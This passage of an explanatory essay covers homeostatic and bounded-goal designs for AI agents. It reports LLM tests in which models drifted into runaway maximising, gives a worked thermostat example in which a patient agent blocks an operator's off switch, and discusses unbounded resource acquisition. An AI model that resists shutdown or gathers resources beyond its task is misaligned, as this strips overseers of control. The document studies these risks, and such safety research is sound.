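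On this account, an agent that has met all its targets has no reason to do anything more. It should also be easier to correct, because its designers build it to expect its setpoints to change, and long-term plans based on the current setpoints would be of little use. Pihlakas includes goals such as avoiding harm to the operators among the needs the agent has to keep in balance.

Pihlakas concedes several difficulties. An agent that always attended to its greatest need might spend all its time running between food and water. Intermediate goals such as gathering money may have no natural upper limit, even if the final goals do. An agent with a very strong safety goal could also put enormous resources into verifying that it had never caused harm. For the last two problems, he proposes diminishing returns, so that each further unit of money or checking is worth less than the one before.

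### Language models asked to keep a balance

Researchers can test the idea on current systems by describing a bounded goal to a language model and letting it act. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, did this with four kinds of task: harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it, keeping one variable near a target, keeping several variables near their targets, and dividing effort between open-ended goals with diminishing returns. They first tested two models, with ten trials of 100 steps on each task. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that they wanted to know whether the runaway behaviour seen in reinforcement learning was still a concern for language models.

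The models often acted sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the goals. Later they began to ignore the target, push a variable ever higher, or pursue one goal and neglect the rest. Sometimes they repeated their own earlier pattern of actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures emerged reliably. But with ten trials per task, even ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere above about 70%. The two models were also released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

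The tests show that stating a bounded goal clearly isn't always enough to produce bounded behaviour. The models received the goals as instructions and were not trained on a reward for meeting them, so the tests can't show what a homeostatic reward would do.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models did more than lose track of the task, since their failures systematically resembled those of a runaway maximiser. Another possible explanation is repetition. A language model tends to continue patterns in its input, so a series of increases could lead to more increases without any tendency to maximise. One could test this by showing the model only the current values and targets, without its past actions. If the drift disappeared, repetition would be the more likely cause.

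### Why a bounded target may not restrain an agent

A more fundamental objection concerns agents that are very good at meeting their targets. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a version of it in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough, without looking for the best. Armstrong pointed out that a maximiser of the same score would do at least as well. A satisficer could therefore accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser or to build one, and for an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be the easiest plan to find.

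This argument shows only that the threshold gives a satisficer no reason to avoid an extreme plan, since a modest plan and an extreme one are both good enough.

An agent that maximises a bounded score has a reason to keep acting after it appears to have reached the maximum. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that an AI told to make a million paperclips could never be certain it had succeeded, so it could always improve its chances a little by counting them again. Similarly, an agent already at its setpoint can improve its chances of staying there with better sensors, spare parts, a larger energy reserve and protection from anyone who might interfere.

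A heating system shows how large this incentive is. Suppose each of its temperature sensors has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the system holds the average reading at exactly 20 °C. More sensors make the average more accurate:

| Sensors | Average squared deviation | Time more than 1 °C off target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.05% |
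| 10 | 0.025 | Less than one part in a billion |

If sensors are free, another one always improves the score. The returns diminish quickly, as Pihlakas recommends, but they never reach zero.

### Costs, bands and horizons

Penalising resource use gives the system a reason to stop acquiring more. If the penalty is the squared deviation plus 0.0025 for each sensor, the best number of sensors is 10. If the penalty per sensor falls to a hundredth of that, the best number rises to 100. An agent that finds ways to get resources at a lower penalty will therefore use more of them, and diminishing returns alone don't prevent this.

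A tolerance band works better here. Suppose the penalty is 1 when the room is more than 1 °C off target and zero otherwise. The best number of sensors is then 3 at the higher price and 5 at the lower one. More precision brings no benefit inside the band, and the risk of leaving it soon becomes tiny as sensors are added. The sensors must still have a price, because without one any reduction in that risk would justify adding another.

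The penalty for using resources also has to cover everything the agent uses. If it applies only to the agent's own motor, the agent can avoid it by getting another machine to do the work. Candia-Rivera's internal variables, such as strain and energy, have this gap because they measure the burden on the machine but not on anyone else.

How far ahead the agent looks matters most for interference. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that an operator will switch the heating system off, after which the room stays 5 °C from its target. The system can block the switch, but doing so interrupts its temperature control for one step and adds 1 °C of deviation. With a level reward and γ = 0.9, the risk of being switched off adds an expected 4.1 °C of discounted deviation, so blocking the switch is worthwhile. With γ = 0.5 it adds only 0.1 °C, and the system leaves the switch alone. Blocking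 becomes worthwhile at a γ of about 0.8.

Pihlakas's claim that a satisfied agent has little reason to resist correction therefore holds for a short-sighted agent but can fail for a patient one. Shortening the agent's horizon has a drawback, because it also needs patience to prepare for disturbances. In the example of the rat given ethanol, warming up before the injection was worthwhile only when γ was above 0.62.

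The designer can also decide what happens to the score after a shutdown. If the score stops, a level reward gives an agent that is off target a reason to be switched off, because shutdown ends the penalties. With drive-reduction reward, an agent 4 units short of its setpoint would lose the reward for recovering, while one already at its setpoint would lose nothing. Drive-reduction reward therefore comes closer to what Pihlakas describes, but only while the agent's needs are met.

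Other proposals give up maximising. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent that starts from the range of actions a person might take and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. The agent is then at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action. If a person would block the off switch once in a million decisions, the agent would do so at most once in 100,000. But a regulator makes decisions for as long as it runs, so even a small risk per decision adds up.

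In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Simon Dima, Simon Fischer and colleagues let the user specify an acceptable region for the expected totals of several quantities. Many policies usually meet this requirement, and the agent can choose between them using a safety criterion, such as preferring those that change its surroundings less. This partly answers Armstrong, because the agent now has a reason to prefer the modest plan. Their algorithm needs a model of the environment and a task that ends, so an agent with recurring needs would have to treat each day, or some other period, as a separate task.
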